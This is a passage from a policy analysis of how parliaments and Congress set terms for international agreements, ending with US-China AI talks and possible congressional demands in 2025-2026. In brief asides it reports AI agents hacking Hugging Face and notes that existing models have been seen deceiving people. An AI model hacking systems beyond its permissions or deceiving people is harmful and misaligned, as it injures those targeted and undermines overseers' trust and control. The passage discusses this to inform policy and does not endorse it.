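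The Parliament had published its conditions that September. It wanted tighter limits on what the Americans could request and a way for Europeans to challenge misuse of their data. Most members were not satisfied with the interim agreement and also resented when it was signed. The US Secretary of State and Treasury Secretary lobbied them, but on 11 February 2010 the Parliament rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196.

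The Parliament restated its conditions in a resolution on 5 May, and the Council adopted new negotiating directives six days later. The EU and the United States signed a second agreement in June, and the Parliament approved it on 8 July by 484 votes to 109. Europol, the EU's police agency, would now check each American request, and a European official would monitor the searches in Washington. The Commission also promised to study a European system that could pick out the relevant records before sending them.

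These were real changes, but the Parliament gave way on its main objection, to SWIFT sending records in bulk. The EU never built its own system. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's use of personal data reported that the American requests were too vague to check properly. Some critics therefore thought the Parliament had gained more recognition for itself than protection for personal data. It had at least established that negotiators should find out what it wanted before they signed.

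The Parliament's veto was effective here partly because the Americans lost access to the data while there was no agreement. The Commission and most member states also wanted a deal, so both sides had reason to return to negotiations quickly.

The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) to strengthen the enforcement of trademarks, patents and copyright. In March 2010 the European Parliament demanded that the negotiators publish their drafts, and it opposed any rule that would cut off people's internet access for repeated copyright infringement. The negotiators published a draft the next month, and the final text did not require governments to disconnect anyone. In November 2010 the Parliament narrowly passed a resolution that called the text a step in the right direction.

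The EU and 22 of its member states signed the agreement in January 2012. People who feared it would lead to policing of the internet then held large protests, especially in Poland and Germany. On 4 July the Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 to 39, with 165 abstentions. There had been no European election since the favourable resolution of 2010. The other countries did not reopen the text for the EU. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

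After the bank-data vote, the Parliament's stated terms gave the Council a usable guide to what it would approve. The ACTA negotiators met several of the Parliament's terms but still lost the vote, because the public had become involved in the meantime. The same could happen to an AI agreement. Legislators are now setting terms on a subject that most voters know little about, and an accident or a protest movement could change what legislators will approve.

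### The European mandate for an AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU but includes all 27 EU members. The treaty sets general principles to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI. It does not limit training or the capabilities of models. The EU took almost four years to go from the Commission's recommendation to ratification.

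| Step under Article 218 | Institution | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends talks and proposes directives | Commission | 18 August 2022 |
| Authorises talks and adopts directives | Council | 21 November 2022 |
| Finishes negotiating | Commission | 17 May 2024 |
| Authorises signature | Council | 28 August 2024 |
| Gives consent | Parliament | 11 March 2026 |
| Approves the convention | Council | 21 April 2026 |

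Two of the 24 points in the Commission's proposed directives required the convention to be compatible with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process", according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022). The Parliament had no vote on the directives, but under the Commission's draft the negotiators would have to follow a law that the Parliament was still negotiating with the Council.

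Point 14 called for clear rules "applicable to public and private entities". The member states did not object to this when they revised the draft, but they did argue about national security. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) contained two versions for them to consider that October. Under one, the EU would try to keep national security out of the convention, because the AI Act does not cover it. The other only stated that national security was each member state's responsibility. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), which the ministers adopted, included that statement. It also allowed the Council to revise the directives as the talks developed, so the Commission could ask for new instructions without starting again.

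Whether the convention should cover private companies became the main dispute in the talks. The United States took part as an observer and, according to press reports, wanted the convention to bind only public authorities, with support from several other countries, including Britain and Canada. Under this approach, each country could still choose to regulate companies. The Commission resisted this limit, and many campaign groups warned that it would leave most of the AI industry out of the convention.

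Article 3 contains the compromise. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main obligations or by taking other appropriate measures.

Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act, according to a declaration attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU can therefore keep its promise on companies with existing rules, and the United States could probably keep its own without passing a comparable law. Governments reached the Paris Agreement in a similar way, by letting each country set its own target.

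The directives helped the EU less in seeking rules for private companies than in keeping the treaty compatible with the AI Act. Other governments could accept a treaty compatible with European law without changing anything at home, but some of them would have had to pass new laws to accept rules for private companies. The EU's demand for those rules therefore depended on other countries' legislatures, as the Senate's demand before Kyoto had.

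The EU, the United States and Britain signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU completed its ratification in Moldova on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

Nobody else had ratified the convention by late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 countries that had signed but not ratified it, and China is not among the signatories. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and the Council of the EU decided that only the EU should join, not its 27 member states. Unless the EU reverses that decision,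 the three ratifications will have to come from the other 19 members, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

The Council might do so because of voting rights. It wants the EU to have 27 votes in the body that will oversee the convention. If the EU does not get them, the Commission is supposed to propose letting the member states join as well. The Council has also told the Commission not to discuss national security in that body. So instructions to a negotiator can continue after ratification, when the parties interpret or amend their agreement.

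### Resolutions on autonomous weapons

In 2018, two parliaments set terms for an agreement on military AI. The talks, held in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

In July, Belgium's Chamber of Representatives asked the government to work for a worldwide ban on the use of such weapons and to make sure that the Belgian armed forces never used them. The government was slow to change its position, and by 2020 it was not among the roughly 30 governments that had called for a ban. It later favoured banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but so did France, Germany and other European countries whose parliaments had not passed such a resolution. The resolution may have helped, but Belgium would probably have moved in that direction anyway.

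The European Parliament passed a resolution on 12 September by 566 votes to 47. It urged the member states to agree on a common position before the next meeting in Geneva that November and to work for negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The member states did neither, and the EU continued to argue in Geneva, as it had before, that humans must remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. A common foreign policy position needs unanimity, and the member states disagreed. Austria wanted a ban, France and Germany had proposed a political declaration, and Britain, still a member, opposed any new treaty.

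The Parliament achieved more when it had a vote. It negotiated the rules of the European Defence Fund with the Council. The fund pays for weapons research and has a budget of almost €8 billion. The regulation they adopted in 2021 denies funding to lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people, but member states remain free to develop such weapons with their own money.

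The 566 votes were a larger majority than the one that later approved the AI convention. But governments could take positions in Geneva without those votes, and the Parliament could not have vetoed a purely military agreement. By contrast, the 95 American senators who voted on climate policy in 1997 could at least expect to vote on the treaty.

### Delay in Britain, party direction in China

The British government negotiates and signs treaties without asking Parliament first. Under a 2010 statute, it must then put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that period, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify, then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can repeat the objection indefinitely, which in theory amounts to a veto. An objection from the House of Lords only requires the government to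 explain why it wants to ratify.

The statute does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and the government largely controls the Commons' timetable. The Commons has never used its power to block a treaty. In January 2024 the Lords voted to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, but the government ratified it three months later.

Parliament has more control when a treaty requires a change in British law, because treaties do not change domestic law by themselves. A limit on training AI models would probably need such a change. A government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass the necessary legislation, so a British negotiator would find it hard to claim that Parliament would reject a reasonable agreement.

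Until Britain left the EU, its parliament had more influence over European laws than it has over treaties. Ministers were not supposed to agree to an EU proposal while a parliamentary committee was still examining it. Jensen and Martinsen describe a Commons committee that reviewed more than 1,000 EU documents a year. It could delay a minister's agreement but, unlike the Danish committee, did not tell the minister what to agree to.

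In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets foreign policy, and a 2023 law on foreign relations states that the party leads all foreign affairs work. The State Council, the country's cabinet, reviews the text that negotiators propose. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then ratifies treaties and other important agreements, while less important ones need only the State Council's approval. There is no well-known case of the Standing Committee rejecting a treaty that the party's leadership wanted.

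Chinese officials can still cite the legislature to explain a delay in ratifying a treaty. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and announced in 2000 that the government had sent it to the National People's Congress, but China has not ratified it. Most foreign observers think the delay is due to the leadership waiting for the United States to ratify, rather than to doubts among legislators.

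### What unequal constraints mean for bargaining

In Tarar's model, the side with the tougher domestic constraint gets the better deal. That would favour the United States in AI talks with China, as long as the agreement needs a vote in Congress. China can read the Senate's resolutions and count the votes, while few people would believe a Chinese negotiator who claimed to be constrained by the National People's Congress.

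But the American advantage is easy to exaggerate. China's leaders also face limits, set by the armed forces, security agencies and industry, and they do not publish them. In the earlier numerical example, a limit of 64 on the other side reduced the result from 65 to 62. A Chinese negotiator might get the same reduction by claiming that the leadership would go no higher than 64, because the Americans have no recorded vote to check the claim against. China would know from the Senate's public demand that 60 was enough, and could open by offering 60.

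Authoritarian governments can also limit their own ability to make concessions. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that China's leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests during a dispute because the protests make it harder for them to back down. This tactic would be harder to use over a technical subject such as computing thresholds than over territory.

Having no legislative veto also gives China an advantage. A Chinese signature is more likely to lead to ratification than an American one, so other governments have less reason to ask for something extra in case approval fails. China could still violate the agreement or leave it, because a leadership that can approve a treaty without opposition can usually abandon one without the legislature objecting or demanding an explanation.

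The EU's investment agreement with China shows how a government can misjudge a legislature unlike its own. The two sides finished the main negotiations in December 2020. In March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions over China's treatment of Uyghurs, and China responded with sanctions that covered several members of the European Parliament, which had to approve the agreement. In May the Parliament voted 599 to 30 to stop considering the agreement until China lifted its sanctions. China did so in 2025, but by then the agreement had lost most of its support in Europe.

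## Congress and the US-China AI talks, 2025 to December 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments began discussing AI in their trade talks, and members of Congress put in writing what they wanted from those discussions. Their five main proposals, one of them from 2025, ranged from a resolution on American dominance to a ban on the most powerful systems. According to the public record, Congress had adopted none of them by early December 2026.

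| Proposal | Sponsors | Main demand | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. Res. 490, November 2025 | Four senators, two from each party | American dominance in AI | None, even if adopted | Not adopted |
| Letter, 18 September 2026 | 29 House Democrats | Shared red lines and a crisis channel | None | Sent |
| Liccardo–Kiley bill, 22 September 2026 | A Democrat and an independent | Binding safeguards that each side can verify | Binding if enacted | Not passed |
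| Letter, 23 September 2026 | 17 Senate Democrats | A formal agreement, and perhaps a mutual pause | None | Sent |
| Casar–Sanders bill, 23 September 2026 | A Democrat and an independent | A ban on superintelligence | Binding if enacted | Not passed |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills and resolutions that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

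### A resolution for American dominance

In early November 2025 President Trump told a television interviewer that he would not let China buy the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for AI. He had earlier said he was considering allowing such sales. Days later Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted a sense resolution with Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who had organised the 2015 letter to Iran. Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Dave McCormick also sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*.

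In most of the eight clauses of *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage*, Coons and Cotton praise existing policy or call for more of it. Two clauses would matter in a negotiation. In one, they insist that American companies build the most powerful supercomputers and the coming AI models on American soil. In the other, they identify China's shortage of computing power as the main obstacle to its progress. According to the preamble, American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors.

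The resolution does not mention an agreement with China, so it sets terms for one only by implication. But its implied demand for American dominance is harder to meet than Senator Jackson's 1972 demand for symmetry, which equal ceilings could satisfy. A country that insists on staying ahead has trouble accepting equal ceilings, because they let the other side catch up. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, but China would have little reason to agree to it. Common safety tests or accident reports are easier to reconcile with the demand for dominance, because they do not affect how far ahead either country is.

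In December 2025, a month after the senators submitted the resolution, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip from the previous generation, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He continued to withhold the newer Blackwell chips, and could therefore claim to have met the senators' request to restrict "the most sophisticated chips".

### Two letters before the September summit

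The debate changed in the months before Trump's planned meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump rejected the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

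On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the group with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims for a dialogue:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
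- a permanent channel for emergencies and for reports of unusual events
- measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI risks

The signatories wanted the dialogue to be "focused and practical". The administration could pursue most of these aims through political commitments, without a vote in Congress.

Five days later 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, went further and asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, adds that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause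 in developing advanced AI. The senators compared the task to the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, in which two hostile governments had found ways to check on each other.

A mutual pause is a symmetry condition, since neither country would have to stop alone. But the senators wanted Congress and the companies to keep strengthening American safeguards during the talks, and they did not make domestic safety rules depend on China. The Byrd–Hagel resolution, by contrast, had opposed new American limits unless developing countries also accepted commitments.

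The number and party of the signatories are weak evidence of whether the Senate would approve an agreement. Seventeen senators are half of the 34 needed to block a treaty and about a quarter of the 67 needed to approve one. Dodd's 1963 resolution on nuclear tests had roughly twice as many sponsors, including a well-known sceptic. All 17 signatories in 2026 came from the opposition party, so a Chinese official could not have learned from the letter what any Republican would accept.

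The senators also cited press reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI at the summit. So they were supporting talks that officials had arranged, although they wanted a more ambitious result.

### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

The most detailed proposal for the talks was a bill from two California members of the House, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent. Liccardo's office announced on 22 September that they would introduce it that day, according to Targeted News Service.

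According to IANS, the bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to seek binding safeguards that each government could verify. The safeguards would cover AI model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reports and compliance checks. The two governments would also set up a hotline for urgent warnings about serious AI risks.

The negotiators would concentrate on four dangers: loss of human control over AI systems, systems that depart from their intended purposes, major cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The listed safeguards do not include a cap on training or a pause in development. An American company could keep building larger models as long as it tested them, allowed audits and reported accidents.

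The word "binding" still makes the bill more demanding than the House Democrats' letter. A political commitment would not satisfy the bill, so the president would have to conclude a treaty or an executive agreement. Unless the companies accepted the audits voluntarily, Congress would probably also have to pass a law requiring them to do so.

The bill would separately require the Commerce Department to seek protection against distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and so copies some of its abilities. American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this. The United States would therefore enter the talks with a commercial demand as well as a safety agenda. China might ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips.

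The bill's other main purpose is to let specialists start work before the politicians agree. It would remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. Under American export rules, for example, sharing certain technical information with a foreign specialist can count as an export that needs a licence. Liccardo argued that both countries needed common safety measures, test procedures and ways to verify compliance before their leaders could negotiate usefully. The history of nuclear testing supports his argument, since the dispute over detecting underground explosions delayed a comprehensive ban for years.

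The experts could not share three kinds of information:

- intellectual property that belongs to a company
- information that could help someone distil a model
- sensitive information on cybersecurity or national security

These restrictions address the concern that China could use safety talks to acquire American technology, but they may also make the talks less useful. To agree on a test for dangerous hacking skills, for instance, specialists have to discuss which attacks a model should fail to carry out, and some of that information is sensitive. A large set of a model's answers would help another laboratory check the test results, but it could also help that laboratory train a copy of the model. Officials would have to decide what specialists could share, and cautious lawyers might allow very little.

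The bill would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The center would bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing and verification. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

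The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month. Under the existing reporting law, Congress receives only finished agreements. Monthly updates would let legislators object while negotiators could still change the text. Administrations would accept updates more readily than demands for drafts, but a short update can omit an important clause.

The order to negotiate is legally the weakest part of the bill, because presidents treat such orders as advice. Congress has much clearer authority to change the rules on contact between experts, fund a testing office, and require reports. Those provisions could help prepare for a later agreement even if a president ignored the order.

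The sponsors had reported no progress by December. Five days before he announced the bill, Liccardo had told Saxena, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet" (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The Casar–Sanders bill and the question of a treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released their bill on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began. It would ban superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that exceeds human cognition across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a model and would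 need its approval before releasing one to the public.

The ban would also cover systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Researchers have already observed deception in existing models, so which systems the ban covered would depend heavily on how the department measured deception.

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. These could be executive agreements and would not have to be treaties in the American sense. Ten days earlier, in a statement published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, Sanders had urged Trump to negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

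The Casar–Sanders bill would require American companies to stop first, whether or not China agreed to anything. In this respect it resembles the 1992 law that ended American nuclear tests. That law allowed tests to resume after 1996 if another country tested, whereas the bill's pause would end when the new department issued its rules. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

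They object that the United States would give up its main bargaining chip before the talks began. Supporters can reply that China would have less reason to suspect the talks were a trick to slow it down. Which effect would be stronger depends on why China is developing advanced AI. An American pause would make a Chinese one easier if China mainly fears falling behind the United States, but if China wants the lead for itself, the pause would give it a chance to take it.

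The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that favours an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban.

### What the two governments agreed to discuss

A first session took place a few days before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of those consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, for the round and called it "very successful". The ministry listed the trade subjects but did not disclose what the AI session had covered. American and Chinese officials had previously discussed AI in Geneva in May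 2024, under President Biden, without announcing any agreement.

At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In American statements the term covers AI in general, whereas Casar and Sanders use it for systems they want to ban, so an agreement "on superintelligence" could mean very different things to the president and to the sponsors of their bill.

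Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that the governments were still setting up the incident channel, through which each would warn the other of serious incidents.

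These are at most political commitments, which do not need a vote in Congress. They partly meet the House Democrats' request for an emergency channel and resemble Liccardo and Kiley's hotline. The governments had not announced common red lines, audits, verification or a pause. Members of Congress can claim little credit for the channel, because the first session came only a few days after the House letter and officials must have planned it earlier.

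Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but it does not explain what they would require, and other accounts of the summit do not support the claim. On the same day, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

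It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. On 23 November the Brookings think tank held an event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were advancing the dialogue and the incident channel.

Trump's rejection of limits that would slow American companies is largely compatible with an exchange of testing methods and a warning channel, because neither imposes such limits. A legislature that wants more from him has to change his mind or control something he needs.

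### Chip bills as an indirect mandate

Congress can control exports of chips that China wants. A law on these exports can affect the AI talks without mentioning them, because it can take away a concession the president might have offered.

In November Trump told an interviewer that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Three groups of legislators had bills that would make such concessions harder or riskier.

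The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026. The bill would give two congressional committees 30 days to review proposed exports of advanced chips to China and other rivals. Congress could then block a sale by joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, and, as under the Iran review law, 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto. The bill would make a chip concession slower and more visible but would not rule it out.

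A bill sponsored by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, would require the administration to work with allied suppliers to keep chipmaking machines from manufacturers in rival countries. If an allied government refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's firms. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the most important machines, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If the bill became law, Trump could not easily offer China access to this equipment.

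Cotton's bill would still allow sales of advanced chips but require a way to track their location. Exporters would have to report diverted chips and tampering. A House committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March. Tracking could eventually help verify an agreement on AI, since inspectors would know where many of the chips were. But China would have to trust the tracking system, and in 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's chips contained security risks such as tracking devices.

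The earlier example of bargaining over a number from 0 to 100 shows what a ban on chip sales might do. The American president would accept 40 or more. Suppose China would accept up to 70 if the agreement included chip sales, but only 50 without them. If Congress bans the sales, the range is 40 to 50 and the midpoint is 45. If Congress allows the sales and they harm the United States by the equivalent of 10 points, the president needs at least 50 and the midpoint rises to 60, which is worth 50 after subtracting the harm. The ban therefore leaves the United States 5 points worse off. If the chips would do more than 20 points of harm, the president should not offer them anyway, so the ban makes no difference.

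| Chip sales | Harm to the United States | Numbers both sides accept | Result | Value after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 0 | 40 to 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Allowed | 10 | 50 to 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Allowed | 20 | 60 to 70 | 65 | 45 |

Supporters and opponents of the bills mainly disagree about the size of that harm. Elizabeth Warren, who signed the senators' letter seeking an agreement, wanted Congress to set chip policy by law so officials could not trade it away in talks with China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of having already done so. Industry groups warned that Cotton's bill would damage American diplomacy by making foreign buyers distrust American products.

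While Congress is still considering a bill, the president can tell China that a good agreement would help him persuade legislators to drop or soften it. Once the bill is law, he can offer relief only if the law lets him, for example through a waiver.

Senator Jackson's other well-known amendment, sponsored with Representative Charles Vanik and adopted in 1974, shows that legislators can control a concession and still not get what they demand in return. It denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, though the president could waive this rule. The Soviet government responded in January 1975 by refusing to put a trade agreement with the United States into effect, and Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell for several years.

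The Cotton and Ricketts bills depended on the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to include both in a large amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill. The Senate then postponed the defence bill until after the November elections. Senators still hoped to add other measures to it then, according to a Roll Call headline, so its contents were not settled. At last report, neither chip bill had become law.

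A provision in the Senate's version would not necessarily become law. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2026 would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the requirement, the House bill did not include it, and the final law left it out.

The administration can also tighten the rules without Congress. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It wanted to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. Because the department made this rule itself, the administration could later relax it as part of an agreement much more easily than it could a law.

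### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The table assumes that all senators vote and all Democrats agree.

| Senate action | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 |
| End debate on a bill | 60 | 4 |
| Adopt a sense resolution, once debate ends | 51 | 0 |
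| Add a reservation to a treaty | 51 | 0 |

A treaty would therefore need votes from at least 11 of the 44 Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who opposes it. This is possible, since 13 Republicans voted for New START in 2010, but that treaty renewed an old form of cooperation and came with money for nuclear weapons. An AI treaty with China would have neither advantage.

The new Democratic majority can do more before an agreement is made than after. It could adopt a resolution setting terms for the talks if a few Republicans helped end debate. It could also hold hearings and put reporting requirements or chip rules into spending bills. But if Trump vetoed an ordinary bill, Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

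Democrats do not yet agree on what to demand. Coons wants American dominance, Van Hollen's group wants Trump to consider a mutual pause, and Casar and Sanders would stop American companies first. Two days after the elections, Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia argued for talks on the narrower ground that China's leaders do not want rogue AI agents hacking their systems either (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A resolution on accidents and emergency warnings would probably unite more of the party than one on limits.

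Domestic AI laws may matter as much to an agreement as any resolution about China, because they could give a president the powers needed to keep a promise made in it. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wants to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. He introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If it became law, a president could promise China that the United States would be able to stop such a system in an emergency.

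The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make developers of the most capable models report incidents and submit to outside reviews. The United States and China could build an agreement on audits around those reviews. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress might combine several AI bills for a vote in December. On 19 November, Jacobs, who had helped lead the House letter on China, released an outline for another AI safety bill with Maloy, a Republican, and Beyer, a Democrat (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). At last report, none of these measures had passed either house.

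Trump remains president until January 2029. Republican senators would more easily support an agreement he negotiated himself than one Democrats pressed on him, so the 11 missing votes depend partly on what he decides to seek. He and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

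## What a mandate for a frontier AI agreement could demand

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, it could set terms for an AI agreement with China before either government has drafted one. Besides a dialogue and a warning channel, the two presidents have reportedly agreed on one point, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said they agreed to this in Shenzhen, but the governments left it out of their written statements.

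Congress could demand five things of an agreement that limits the training of AI models. The sample sentences below do not come from any bill.

### Equal limits on the same dates

> Illustration: "The United States should accept no limit on training AI models unless the same limit binds China from the same date."

This repeats Senator Jackson's 1972 demand and adds a timetable. It would appeal to legislators who distrust China, to companies that fear having to stop while Chinese competitors continue, and probably to the 17 Democratic senators who asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. It would also make approval easier, because opponents could no longer object that only the United States was holding back.

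China could probably accept a demand for equal limits, but the demand would do little to improve the terms for the United States. When Jackson asked for equality, the Soviet Union had more missile launchers, so equal limits were a Soviet concession. The United States has much more computing power for AI than China does, so an equal cap would mainly restrict American companies.

If Congress demanded equality, it would have to decide what should be equal. Suppose each country could use at most 10^25 operations to train a model. American companies could still run many more copies of their models than Chinese companies could, because they have more chips. China might therefore ask for equal numbers of chips. Jackson's amendment left a similar question open, and senators were still arguing about it seven years later.

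Equal terms are easiest to demand when the United States already follows the rule. On 15 September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey sent a letter asking Trump to get China to commit that AI would never launch nuclear weapons by itself. A provision they had written into the fiscal 2025 defence law already required human involvement in the United States, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*. If Bessent's account is right, they got much of what they wanted. But President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024, so the letter may not have been the reason.

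### Verification before any limit binds

> Illustration: "No limit should bind American developers until American inspectors have confirmed China's list of its large AI data centers."

Of the possible demands, verification probably has the widest support. Van Hollen's group of senators asked for technological verification, and Liccardo and Kiley want safeguards that each government can check. The Republicans whose votes a treaty would need are unlikely to accept less. Demanding verification could improve the terms as well as ease approval, since a limit that China could secretly ignore is worth little to the United States.

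Congress risks demanding more certainty than inspectors can provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well governments could find AI chips. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt development of superintelligence. Data centres with 100,000 leading chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. The estimate is uncertain at 1,000 chips, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

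Scher and colleagues also expect it will take two to five years to develop chips that can report on their own use and withstand covert tampering by a government. Until then, inspectors would need to visit in person. If Congress insisted on accounting for every chip, it could rule out a deal for years. The sample clause is easier to meet because it covers only large data centres. Negotiators made a similar choice in 1963, when they left underground nuclear tests out of the test ban.

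China would expect the same access to American data centres, so a demand for verification would begin to conflict with protecting company secrets.

### No transfer of model secrets

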